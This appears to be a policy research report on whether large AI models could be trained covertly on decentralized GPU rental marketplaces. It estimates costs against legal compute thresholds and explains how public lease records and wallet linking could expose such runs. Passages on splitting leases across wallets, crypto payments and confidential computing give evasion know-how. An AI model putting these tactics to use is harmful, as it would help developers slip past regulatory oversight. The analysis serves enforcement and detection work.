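Four projects have trained sizeable models from scratch over the internet. The FLOP totals for Consilience and Covenant-72B come from the rule of six operations per parameter for each training token.

| Run | Parameters | Total FLOP | Who supplied the GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (October to November 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 approved sponsors, with up to 112 H100s at a time |
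| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (published March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with at least eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (May to June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | Anyone who met the entry requirements, alongside Pluralis's own servers |

None of these organisers is known to have rented the GPUs from a marketplace. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience used invited participants, while Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were open to strangers, who joined for rewards or out of interest. Some of them may have rented their machines, but nobody has published a run in which one customer leased GPUs from many owners and trained a large model on them. All four runs were public, so they don't show whether such training could be kept secret.

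Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 shows most clearly how distance slows training. Its servers exchanged updates every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes, using 8-bit numbers. When all the servers were in the United States, an exchange took 103 seconds and the GPUs computed for 96% of the time. Adding servers in Europe raised the exchange time to 382 seconds. Adding Asia raised it to 469 seconds, and the GPUs then computed for 83% of the time. The finished model was weak, but Epoch AI rates it about level with another model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute.

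Judging a model by its training FLOP alone can be misleading. Consilience, from the company Nous Research, was trained with nearly five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, yet Lidin and colleagues found that it scored 24.2% on MMLU, an exam with four choices per question, where guessing would score about 25%.

Covenant-72B scored much higher on the same exam, at 67.1%. That is slightly above the score of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as much text, though Llama 2 did better on some other tests. Covenant AI ran the project on Templar, the reward-funded network. Participants joined and left freely, and an average of about 17 contributed to each round. As of March 2026, the run was the largest of its kind. Pluralis-8B, which finished three months later, used about a fifteenth as much computing.

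Covenant-72B's GPUs spent 94.5% of the time computing, but at only about 24% of peak speed. That figure assumes each participant used eight B200s to process about 11.8 million pieces of text in a 20-minute round, as the run's settings imply. Pluralis-8B also averaged 24%, while INTELLECT-1 reached 36% to 41%. A single well-run data centre might reach 40%. At 24% instead of 40%, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take about 13 months instead of eight with the low estimate of 120 H100-equivalents, and about eight days instead of five with the high estimate. These times don't account for any loss of quality from training in separate groups.

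Avraham and colleagues report that their training run was 63% as efficient as a data centre, measured as text processed per unit of advertised computing power. Part of the loss came from the spare machines they kept on most layers so that the run would not slow when others left.

### How far this could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that training at the scale of the most advanced models is technically feasible over the internet, but that decentralized projects are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The largest decentralized training runs at the time used about 1,000 times less computing power than the leading models. The amount they used had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for the leading models. If both rates held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

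Epoch AI doubts that they will hold, and uses older networks to estimate how much hardware volunteers might contribute. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. A network of that size could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin mining equipment was worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

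This forecast should still concern regulators, because the legal thresholds are far below the frontier. Covenant-72B used almost half of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP. Its average of 17 servers held about 135 B200s, equivalent to roughly 310 H100s, and the same group could reach 10^24 in about six months without pauses. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is 21 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. At 20-fold growth a year, a run would cross it in the spring of 2027. Growth may already have slowed, however, since Covenant-72B falls within Epoch AI's range for the largest runs of 2025, which went up to 6 × 10^23.

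Someone who wants to avoid attention might train a model on scattered GPUs even at half the efficiency of a data centre. A common view in the industry is that such networks are good for running finished models and not much else. That makes commercial sense for customers who are free to choose a data centre, because a company that can afford to train a leading model can also afford a data centre, where the same chips do more work. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) also warns, in its review of earlier work, that decentralized training may be further along than many researchers realise.

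### What is different on a rental marketplace

The ability to choose machines gives a renter a clear advantage over the organisers of these public runs. Pluralis had to accept whatever its contributors owned, within limits, but a marketplace customer can ask for 50 servers of the same model and test each one before relying on it. The 2026 shortage would probably force a large renter to take a mixture, though in Pluralis's small-scale tests, training tolerated machines whose speeds differed by as much as ten to one, provided the software sent more work to the faster ones.

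Machines dropping out is a more expensive problem. Pluralis-8B had about 60 outside machines at a time, and machines left 607 times in roughly five weeks, so the average stay was between three and four days. Each new machine spent 400 steps, about five and a half hours, bringing its copy up to date before it did any useful work, and a renter would pay for those hours. Rented machines might well stay longer than volunteers' machines, since their owners earn money for every hour, but an owner can still withdraw a machine when a lease ends or someone offers more.

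Losing many machines at once is worse. INTELLECT-1 lost four of its 12 servers together, and the team chose to go back to a saved copy. Pluralis-8B had a similar mass departure and recovered on its own within a few thousand steps. But Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model entirely on its own servers and kept four of its own machines on each part in between. A covert renter would also need some dependable hardware, or have to pay for many spares.

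Strangers may also cheat. In Covenant-72B, a checking program tested whether each participant's update improved the model and whether it helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. The second test exposes people who copy someone else's work. INTELLECT-2 required a kind of digital fingerprint with every answer, which a trusted machine could check up to 100 times faster than the volunteer had produced the answer. These projects credited or paid people for results, which gave them a reason to fake results. A marketplace provider earns money for time, and the renter's own software does the work, so the more likely fraud is supplying a weaker GPU than the listing promised, which a speed test would reveal. A provider could still try to sabotage the model, and the renter would need checks like Covenant-72B's to notice.

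The hardest problem for a secretive renter may be that the model ends up on other people's computers. With DiLoCo, every group holds a complete copy, so any provider who can read the server's memory could take the whole model. In INTELLECT-2, each volunteer routinely downloaded it. This did not matter to those teams, which published their models anyway, but a single curious provider could steal a secretive renter's model and expose the training run.

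Splitting the model reduces the risk because each outside machine holds only some of the layers. Pluralis had machines on every part of the model and stored regular copies, so the claim by Avraham and colleagues that no single party ever has all the parameters seems doubtful for their own run. The claim appears to hold for the outside contributors, as long as none of them controlled machines on several parts. An investigator who seized one contributor's computer would have found only a few layers, which could not work without the rest.

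## Pricing a covert training run on these marketplaces

The cost of a training run depends on its size, how much work a rented GPU does in an hour, and the hourly price. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second performs 0.4 × 10^15 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 694,000 H100-hours. A run at the EU's threshold would take ten times as many, and one at California's would take a hundred times as many.

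DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. This conversion gives 2.1 million for a run of that size (3 × 10^24 FLOP), so it underestimates the GPU-hours needed a little, even for a well-run data centre.

### What an hour costs

The one-year contract price of an H100 was $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Later figures are higher but erratic. On the trading platform Ornn, the price reached $3.28 on 7 September, 22% more than a month earlier, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives mid-October prices of $2.74, from an index of completed rentals, and $3.53, the median of 36 advertised rates. The newest price is $2.95 on 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*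 (2026).

These measures cover different kinds of rental, so they don't add up to a trend. The table uses $2.95.

| Size of run | Efficiency | H100-hours | Cost | H100s needed for 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | Data centre (40% of peak) | 0.69 million | $2.0 million | 290 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Data centre | 6.9 million | $20 million | 2,900 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Data centre | 69 million | $205 million | 29,000 |
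| 10^24 FLOP | One third of that | 2.1 million | $6.1 million | 870 |
| 10^25 FLOP | One third of that | 21 million | $61 million | 8,700 |
| 10^26 FLOP | One third of that | 208 million | $615 million | 87,000 |

The last three rows allow for slow connections between owners. Running at 24% of peak speed, as Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B did, multiplies the GPU time by 1.7. Training in separate groups multiplies it again, by between 1.7 and 2.5 for the 109 eight-GPU servers that would hold 870 H100s, based on extrapolation from results with eight groups. Together, the two losses multiply GPU time by roughly three or four. For the thousand or so servers in a 10^25 run, the multiplier could reach six, so the one-third figure is generous to the renter at that scale.

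The two losses have different legal effects because the thresholds count operations performed. Idle GPUs raise the bill without adding any FLOP, so a renter who only wanted to cross 10^24 FLOP would pay about $3.4 million. A renter who wanted a model as good as one trained with 10^24 FLOP in a data centre would have to train for longer, perhaps to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and pay the full $6.1 million.

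Neither figure includes staff, data, spare machines or failed attempts. DeepSeek's published GPU-hours for V3 similarly exclude its earlier research and experiments. A team new to this kind of training could easily spend as much on tests as on the final run.

### Which runs the market could supply

These marketplaces could support a training run of 10^24 FLOP. At the lower efficiency, the run would need 870 H100-equivalents, which is 15% of the high supply estimate of 5,800. At the higher efficiency, it would need 290. The low supply estimate is only 120, so if that is correct, the renter would have to accept a much longer run.

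Comparing spending leads to a similar conclusion. The five marketplaces together report or project about $167 million in yearly revenue. Less than 4% of that would cover $6.1 million, but this is nearly twice what renters spent on Akash in 2025. All of Akash's 2025 revenue would have bought 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP at the March contract price, or 1.5 × 10^24 at the November price, if the GPUs had run as efficiently as in a data centre. At one third of that efficiency, the November figure falls to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

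Over 100 days, a 10^25 FLOP run would take half of the high supply estimate at data-centre efficiency, and one and a half times that estimate at the lower efficiency. A $61 million run would cost more than all customers of the five marketplaces now spend in an average 100 days, which is about $46 million. A buyer that large would also push up the price.

These marketplaces could not support a training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even at data-centre efficiency, it would cost more than the five marketplaces earn in a year and require five times the high estimate of supply.

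### Which assumptions matter most

GPU supply matters more than anything else. The next table shows how long each run would take with different combinations of marketplaces. The shorter time in each cell assumes data-centre efficiency, and the longer one assumes a third of that efficiency.

| Hardware the renter can get | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low estimate: 120 H100s | 8 months to 2 years | 7 to 20 years | 66 to 200 years |
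| High estimate, Akash and Vast.ai only: 750 | 39 to 116 days | 13 months to 3 years | 11 to 32 years |
| The same plus io.net: 2,500 | 11 to 34 days | 4 to 11 months | 3 to 9 years |
| The same plus Aethir: 5,800 | 5 to 15 days | 50 to 150 days | 16 months to 4 years |

Renting from several marketplaces helps mainly because it adds io.net and Aethir. Without them, a renter in the high case could still reach 10^24 FLOP in under four months, but would need more than a year to reach 10^25, the EU's threshold. A run above that threshold therefore depends on two companies that could check their customers.

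A longer run needs fewer GPUs. At the lower efficiency, a renter training for a year would need 240 H100s instead of 870 for 10^24 FLOP, and 2,400 instead of 8,700 for 10^25. The total bill stays about the same, but owners have more time to withdraw their machines and others have more time to notice the run. Training methods also keep improving, so a two-year run would probably produce an outdated model.

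Price matters less than the number of GPUs available. Akash budgeted $1.50 an hour for an H100 early in 2026, while October's advertised median was $3.53. At the lower efficiency, a 10^24 FLOP run would cost $3.1 million at the first price and $7.4 million at the second. Neither cost would stop a well-funded developer.

A renter could also look for cheaper chips. On 14 November, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed the A800, a version of the A100 made for China, from $0.47 an hour on Vast.ai, with only two offers. Since an A100 does about a third of an H100's work, that is roughly $1.46 per H100-equivalent. Newer chips cost more for the same work. EconoTimes listed the B200 at $9.52 an hour, or about $4.14 per H100-equivalent, and the H200 at $6.88 an hour.

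### What a model of each size could do

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary, but a common one is that matching a given model takes a third as much training compute each year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and early 2024, were each trained with around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 had beaten the original GPT-4 on many tests with about a seventh as much. If progress has continued at the same threefold rate since then, a skilled team in late 2026 could match DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and do better with 10^24.

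Covenant-72B gives reason to doubt that a covert team would benefit fully from recent progress in training efficiency. Its developers needed about 60% as much computing as Meta used in 2023 for Llama 2 70B, a model of similar ability. That is less than a twofold gain in almost three years, while the common estimate of progress implies a gain of nearly 20-fold. Some of the shortfall may come from training over the internet, but using recent advances also takes skill and good data, which GPU marketplaces don't provide.

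A model trained covertly with 10^24 FLOP could therefore be anything from a competent chatbot by 2023 standards to one better than DeepSeek-V3. Either would be well behind the leading models of December 2026.

With 10^25 FLOP, a skilled team could probably build a model that writes and tests software over many steps. Kimi K2.5, an open model, can do this, and its training took between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb, applied to the parameters it uses at any one time. SemiAnalysis credits Kimi K2.5 and other open models with a surge in demand for GPUs in early 2026. A 10^26 FLOP run could plausibly match the best models of 2025, though one of them, Grok 4, took several times that much, judging by Epoch AI's comparison with training runs done over the internet.

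### Fine-tuning and other smaller jobs

Many harmful uses of AI don't require a new model, because anyone can download an open one and fine-tune it (train it a little further on chosen examples). Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, or short pieces of text, takes 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is about 290 H100-hours, or $860. The job would take less than a day on two eight-GPU servers in the same building, so slow internet links would not affect it.

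The draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training is also easy to reach. At data-centre efficiency, reaching it would cost about $205,000 and take 29 H100s 100 days. The 83 GPUs that Akash might supply in the high case could do this in 35 days, or in 105 days at a third of the efficiency. Akash's wallet route therefore matters a good deal for further training at this scale, though not for larger runs.

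Generating the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning is also cheap. Ornn Data's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimates that running an open model on fully used rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million word-pieces of output. At those rates, a hundred billion word-pieces of attempts would cost $12,000 to $35,000, plus the cost of updating the model.

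Very little of this counts toward the EU's or California's compute thresholds. The starting model's abilities came from somebody else's training run, which may have cost millions of dollars, and the fine-tuning uses at most a thousandth of the compute needed to reach either threshold.

### Renting from a cloud company or buying chips

Even on the high supply estimate, the marketplaces hold less than 0.04% of the world's AI hardware, which Epoch AI counted at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. A covert developer could instead rent from an ordinary cloud provider through a front company set up to hide who is placing the order.

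At October's $2.74, such a developer would pay about $19 million for a 10^25 run in one data centre, compared with $61 million on the marketplaces at the lower efficiency. The developer would also get fast links, identical machines and engineers to replace faulty ones.

The drawback is that one seller knows the size of the whole order, even if the front company hides its owner. The seller has a contract and bank or card payments, and it can see one customer's cluster running for months. A single request from an authority about large customers could expose the run.

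A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 12,600 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The size of that order alone would not necessarily look strange. SemiAnalysis describes cloud deals for 24,000 to 48,000 of the slightly faster GB300. But those deals last four or five years and mostly go to established AI companies, so an unknown firm asking for a similar cluster for 100 days would invite questions.

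In the spring of 2026, a front company might also have struggled to find a seller. SemiAnalysis found that cloud companies could choose among customers, demand longer contracts and ask for more money upfront. By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, links it to Anthropic returning chips, SpaceX cutting its rents, and US curbs on Chinese companies' remote access, which may free capacity for others. H100 prices still rose that week, so the surplus may not have reached older chips. If it does, cloud companies with empty servers will have more reason to accept an unfamiliar customer, and developers will have less reason to put up with a marketplace.

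Buying chips avoids the need for a rental provider. At $2.95 an hour, renting one H100 for a year costs about $25,800, roughly what the chip cost new. Buying makes most sense for someone who plans several runs or can sell the hardware afterwards. Resale may have become easier since July 2026, when Compute Exchange opened a secondary market for used H100s and A100s (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026).

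An owner has full control of the machines, and no stranger can copy the model from them. But the owner needs a building, power and technicians, and the chips leave a paper trail. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported on Chinese filings that tied a site in Shanghai to an advanced Nvidia rack used as collateral for a $14 million loan. It also reported that Nvidia had told manufacturers to hold server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Purchases would get the closest scrutiny under Wasil and colleagues' proposal for financial monitoring.

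### Who would pay more to use a marketplace

At a third of the efficiency, a marketplace run costs about three times as much as the same run in a data centre. Avoiding the EU's or California's rules is hardly worth the extra cost. Hiding a 10^25 run would cost about $40 million extra, probably far more than the safety evaluations that the EU requires. If the hardware existed for a 10^26 run, hiding it would cost about $410 million extra, far more than California's penalties.

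A developer might accept the extra $4 million if the draft treaty were in force, because the treaty would ban training a 10^24 FLOP model. But the treaty would also shrink the supply of GPUs for rent. A single server with eight H100s falls below its limit of 16, but a data centre with three such servers linked together would have to declare them. Much of the marketplaces' best hardware is in data centres, so current supply estimates probably overstate what a renter could find under the treaty.

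Under current export controls, a Chinese company that cannot get a licensed cluster of more than 760 H100s abroad might rent GPUs from many small owners instead. But renting a cluster just under that size from one cloud company needs no licence, and it would be cheaper and more reliable than a marketplace for training runs of up to several times 10^24 FLOP.

The marketplaces are more useful to a group that already holds cryptocurrency and would risk losing it by converting it to ordinary currency, such as hackers working for a sanctioned state. Ordinary cloud providers usually expect a bank payment and a plausible company, while Akash customers who pay from a crypto wallet need neither. But such a group may have little use for a large new model when it can fine-tune an open one for less than $1,000.

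## What the token records would and would not show

Anyone can read Akash's lease records without a court order. They list each lease's hardware, price, and dates, along with the wallet addresses of the renter and the provider, but they include no names and almost nothing about the software that ran.

### What Akash publishes about each lease

Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?* lists most of the public fields. Akash Network's *API reference* adds the hardware in each bid and the money that passes through the deposit. The table's last column shows roughly what an investigator would find if one wallet rented eight H100s for 100 days at $2.35 an hour each, the one-year contract price in March 2026.

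| Record | Public fields | Entry for eight H100s over 100 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Renter's address, minimum hardware, preferred region, maximum price, and a hash (digital fingerprint) of the instructions | One request, whose number usually gives its starting block |
| Bid | Provider's address, hardware offered, price per block | Eight H100s at 31,333 millionths of an ACT per block |
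| Lease | Both addresses, price, first and last block | About 1,440,000 blocks |
| Deposit account | Money paid in and money passed to the provider | About 45,120 ACT, or $45,120 |

Akash counts time in blocks, which arrive about every six seconds, or 14,400 a day. An investigator can calculate GPU-hours by multiplying the number of GPUs by the number of blocks and by six seconds, then dividing by 3,600. For this lease of eight H100s over 1,440,000 blocks, that gives 8 × 1,440,000 × 6 ÷ 3,600 = 19,200 H100-hours. A renter cannot change the number of GPUs during a lease, so the same calculation covers the whole period.

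Prices are easy to misread because they are given in millionths of an ACT. Akash Network's guide to the life of a lease says that a lease at 8,500 millionths per block for 5,000 blocks costs 4.25 ACT, but the correct figure is 42.5. Investigators can check their conversions against the deposit account, which shows the total that went to the provider. The provider's AKT income is a poor check if providers first receive ACT, as Akash Network's *Application Layer*, a guide for developers, indicates.

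Akash Network's documents are inconsistent about how much of the renter's instructions is public. The *Architectural Overview* describes the manifest as "a public, cryptographically signed document on the blockchain". According to the field list and the lifecycle guide, only the manifest's hash goes on the blockchain, and the manifest itself is sent to the provider. These two documents are more specific and probably right, and the overview seems to use "manifest" loosely to mean the request.

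If a provider later hands over a manifest, an investigator can still compute its hash and check whether it matches the one in the lease. When a renter changes the software during a lease, a new hash appears on the blockchain. Identical hashes under two wallets suggest that both wallets' leases used the same instructions, though customers who copy the same public template would also have identical hashes. Different hashes prove little, because even the smallest edit to a manifest changes its hash.

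The hardware entry is less reliable than the price. Providers describe their own machines, and auditors can sign those descriptions on the blockchain. Akash's engineers acknowledged in mid-2026 that renters had no trustworthy signal of a provider's authenticity, although the overview concludes that hardware claims "are not self-reported". However, a renter who pays $18.80 an hour for months has presumably checked that the eight H100s are real.

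### When the blockchain shows only a deposit

io.net, Aethir and Vast.ai appear to record leases only in their own accounts. A renter who buys Vast.ai credit through BitPay, for example, leaves a public transfer to BitPay, which also collects payments for many unrelated merchants. A payment of $45,120 could cover one eight-H100 server for 100 days or 200 such servers for 12 hours, and the transfer would look the same. The amount sets a rough ceiling on the computation the renter could have bought. At $2.35 per H100-hour, it buys 19,200 H100-hours, enough for about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP at data-centre efficiency, or somewhat more on cheaper chips. An investigator would have to ask Vast.ai for the hardware and dates.

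Akash's Console combines public leases with private customer records. The operator keeps logins, payment records and the description of each deployment that a customer submits, because the Console uses that description to build the manifest, according to the API reference. The description lists the software package and the commands to start it. The operator's records could therefore show an authority more about what a customer paying by card ran than the blockchain would.

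The operator may now have less information about a customer's identity than it used to. Akash Network's *How funding works* describes trial credits that new customers can get without a card, which appears to reverse the card requirement of September 2025. If a customer uses only the trial, the operator may have nothing but an email address or a Google or GitHub login.

### From a wallet to a customer's name

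An investigator would first collect the leases. According to Akash Network's *Queries and transactions*, anyone can list any wallet's deployments, check its balance and export the results for analysis. The same tool can list leases by provider, which is more useful when the investigator has no suspect yet. Akash had 61 providers in June 2026, so 61 searches would cover the whole marketplace.

Next, the investigator looks for wallets that belong to the same renter. The best evidence is a spending grant, which lets one wallet pay for deployments with another's funds, up to a set amount. Akash Network's *Authorized Spend* shows how to look up such a grant from the two addresses. The grant proves a financial link but not common ownership, since the funding wallet may belong to an employer or a grant programme.

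Ordinary transfers are weaker evidence of common ownership. Two wallets that received AKT from the same private address may well have one owner, but a large exchange can pay thousands of unrelated customers from one address.

Lease timing helps link two wallets to the same renter only if their leases repeatedly start together. A single match is unremarkable, because renters opened 43,540 new leases on Akash in the first quarter of 2026, or about one every three minutes, according to Messari data reported by TokenPost. If two unrelated wallets each opened one lease a day at random times, the chance of both starting within five minutes of each other on a given day would be about 0.7%, and ten such days in a row would be almost impossible. But unrelated wallets can keep the same timetable, because many customers run scheduled jobs on the hour, and the free trial that Akash introduced in September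 2025 closed deployments automatically after 24 hours.

The investigator can then add up the GPU-hours. Since some links are much stronger than others, it makes sense to calculate a low total from single wallets and spending grants, and a higher one that also counts links based on shared funding and timing. If only the higher total crosses a legal threshold, the case depends on how reliable those weaker links are.

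To find a name, the investigator traces the AKT back from the address that paid for the ACT, through any earlier wallets, to an exchange. Software can do much of the tracing, but somebody has to establish which addresses belong to which exchange. *BlockSci* (2017), which describes a blockchain analysis tool, explains that this labelling requires dealing with the service providers and cannot be automated at scale. Companies such as Chainalysis and Elliptic specialise in this labelling. Once an address has a label, the tool copies it to every address it has grouped with that one, so a single mistaken link between addresses can attach a real person's name to a stranger's leases.

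Finally, an authority asks the exchange for the customer's name, which a compliant exchange will already have recorded. The name identifies the account holder, who may have sold the tokens before anyone rented a GPU, so the authority still needs evidence connecting that person to the leases.

### How accurate address-linking is

Most research on linking addresses concerns Bitcoin, which works differently from Akash. A Bitcoin wallet usually holds separate coins at many addresses. To make a large payment, the wallet combines several coins, and each needs its owner's signature. Analysts therefore assume that one person controls all the addresses the coins came from.

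*Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) calls this multi-input rule the safest, most effective and most studied of the linking methods. It cites one of the few tests against real wallets, in which Jonas Nick (2015) used a flaw in a wallet program to learn which addresses belonged to 37,585 wallets. Nick found that the rule could identify about 69% of a wallet's addresses on average, so an investigator's total would leave out the rest.

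*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) attributes the multi-input rule's success partly to people who reuse addresses and combine coins when they don't need to. (Fretter worked for Elliptic.) On Akash, a wallet reuses its address by default, so all its leases are already linked. But each account has a single balance, like a bank account, with no separate coins to combine, so the rule cannot show that two Akash wallets have the same owner.

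Linking can also group unrelated people together. Some Bitcoin users combine their payments to protect their privacy, and a program that applies the multi-input rule will treat all of them as one person. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* warns that wrong groupings can lead to missed or false convictions.

*Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) found very large groups of addresses that its methods had probably created by mistake. Some transactions carried the signatures of several users. Cardano also lets someone build an address that refers to another person's account, which makes two owners look like one. Akash's spending grants could cause similar mistakes.

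It is hard to say how common such errors are. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) reports that researchers lack verified data on who owns which address, so many studies of new clustering methods examine the resulting groups of addresses without measuring how accurate they are.

Courts have accepted the methods anyway. In February 2024, a federal judge in Washington allowed evidence from Chainalysis's software in the trial of Roman Sterlingov, whom prosecutors accused of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The company's witness could not give a measured error rate, but the judge gave weight to investigators' experience of the software in other cases. A jury convicted Sterlingov the following month. The decision is good evidence that an American court will hear this kind of analysis, but it is little help in judging how often the analysis is wrong. The case also concerned Bitcoin.

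None of these studies tested Akash. The Console's operator knows which customer is behind each wallet it manages. With its help, researchers could apply their linking methods to those wallets and compare the results with the real customers. The methods would probably do better on card customers than on a renter who was hiding, because card customers have no reason to separate their wallets.

### Finding eight H100s among 126,025 leases

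An ordinary eight-H100 server would stand out on the public ledger. A single 100-day lease would cost $45,120, which is about 1,800 times the 2025 average of $25.03 and 1.4% of everything renters spent on Akash that year.

An investigator could notice the lease of eight H100s on its first day, without waiting 100 days. Messari counted an average of 583 active leases in the first quarter of 2026. There were 43,540 new leases over those 90 days, so the average lease lasted about 29 hours. Lease revenue was $253,250, or about $4.80 a day per active lease. The eight H100s would cost $451 a day, more than 90 times as much.

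Both averages include many small jobs that use no GPU, so comparing the server with them overstates how unusual it is. It is still large compared with other GPU rentals. Renters used an average of 84 GPUs on Akash that quarter, and eight more would have raised that figure by almost a tenth.

Suppose the renter instead spreads the same use over many wallets and leases. At the 2025 average spend per lease, $45,120 would pay for about 1,800 leases, or 1.4% of the 126,025 that renters opened that year. Over 100 days, that would add 18 leases a day to the usual 345. Nobody would notice the increase, and no single payment would look unusual. Transaction fees would not discourage the renter. Daodu reports Akash's projection that fees on Solana for its whole marketplace would total only 0.075 SOL a day, or about $7.

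Small leases are much less practical for training, however. Twenty-five dollars pays for 80 minutes on an eight-H100 server. Each new machine in the Pluralis-8B run needed about five and a half hours to catch up before it did useful work, so with that method the lease would end before the server contributed anything. The same $25 would rent a single GPU for almost 11 hours, but GPUs leased separately might be in different buildings, without the fast links inside a server.

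Using many wallets is easier than using many short leases, but it hides less. If 36 wallets each rent one eight-H100 server for 100 days, an investigator who sorts leases by hardware and daily price will find all 36, though not the fact that they belong together.

A training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would be too large to hide among Akash's small leases. At $2.35 per GPU-hour and a third of the efficiency of a data centre, it would cost about $4.9 million. That is as much as 196,000 average leases cost, and more than one and a half times the number of new leases in 2025.

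An investigator can use the public total of GPUs in use to rule out some runs without linking any wallets. Renters were using 119 GPUs on Akash on 23 June 2026. If one renter had been using all of them through different wallets, and all had been H100s working at data-centre efficiency for 100 days, they would have performed about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than half the treaty limit.

The total is less reassuring about smaller jobs. Reaching the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would take 29 H100s 100 days at data-centre efficiency. That is about a quarter of the GPUs in use on Akash in June. A renter could fit a job of that size within the total, and an investigator would need good links between wallets to tell that renter from a dozen unrelated customers. The total also excludes GPUs that the same renter leases elsewhere.

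### Large renters with nothing to hide

A search for heavy users will mostly turn up businesses. Javed reported in early 2026 that AkashML, Akash's own service for running open models, was processing 1.7 billion word-pieces a day through OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different companies. At Ornn Data's estimated cost of $0.12 to $0.35 per million word-pieces of output, handling that traffic would take about $200 to $600 of rented hardware a day, compared with $451 for the eight-H100 server. The estimate is rough because much of the traffic is input, which costs less to process, and hardware rarely runs at full capacity. But a popular chatbot service and a small training cluster could leave similar lease records.

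Resellers can look like even larger customers. Axe Compute's agreements for Aethir's capacity in April 2026 were worth enough to rent about 570 H100s. If Aethir published its leases as Akash does, Axe Compute might appear as one customer with enough hardware to reach 10^24 FLOP in 51 days at data-centre efficiency. But its own customers would be using the GPUs, and they would not appear in the record. A covert renter could be one of them, so an investigator who identified the reseller would still have to ask for its customer list.

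Akash's Console could produce the same kind of false alarm. Akash Network's draft design *Automatic Escrow Top Up* proposes using spending grants to add money to deployments under the wallets that the Console manages. If those grants come from one company wallet, a program that links wallets could easily mistake thousands of customers who pay by card for a single large renter. An analyst should label the Console's funding wallets before running such a program.

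These false alarms are manageable while Akash is small. Fewer than 600 leases are active at a time, so one analyst could review every expensive one by hand and recognise the well-known services. A marketplace a hundred times larger would need automatic filters, and errors in those filters would matter much more.

### What the ledger leaves out

The ledger does not record whether the rented GPUs were busy, or whether they trained a model, answered users' questions or mined cryptocurrency. The manifest might help if a provider supplied it, but it may name only a common software package that loads the real program later.

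In the second quarter of 2026, Akash worked on support for InfiniBand, a type of fast link that large training jobs use between servers, according to Akash Network's engineering summary. A request for several servers with InfiniBand would be one of the few hints of training that an outsider might see before a lease begins.

The other is confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory so that the provider cannot read it. Renters can already request it through the Console's interface. It would make a provider a much less useful witness and protect a secretive renter's model from theft. Hospitals and banks also have good reasons to use it, so choosing it is not evidence of wrongdoing.

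Privacy coins, mixers and people who buy tokens for somebody else can break the money trail before it reaches the renter's own exchange account. Even if they hide the source of the money completely, the public lease records still show each server's GPUs, price and dates.

### Compared with a cloud contract paid through a bank

Suppose a company rents the same eight H100s from an ordinary cloud provider and pays $13,500 a month by bank transfer. The bank records who paid whom and the provider records what the customer rented, but nobody else can see either record. The payment would look like a normal business expense, so the bank would have little reason to report it.

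| What an investigator wants | Akash, paid from a wallet | Vast.ai, paid in cryptocurrency | Cloud contract, paid through a bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payer's name | From an exchange, if the trail reaches one | Perhaps from Vast.ai or its payment company | From the bank or the cloud provider |
| Amount paid | Public | Public transfer to a payment company | Private |
| Hardware and dates | Public | In Vast.ai's records | In the cloud provider's records |
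| A search across all customers | Open to anyone | Vast.ai only | Cloud provider only |

If investigators already have a suspect's name, the bank-paid contract is far more useful than Akash's ledger, because they can get the payment records with one legal request and the full order with another. The ledger is more useful when they have no suspect, because an official anywhere can scan the whole marketplace for large GPU leases in an afternoon, which no bank regulator can do with cloud contracts.

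Token payments on Akash reveal more than bank payments would about whether a large run exists, even if the renter is dishonest. They reveal less about who is behind the run, and a renter who has planned carefully may never be identified.

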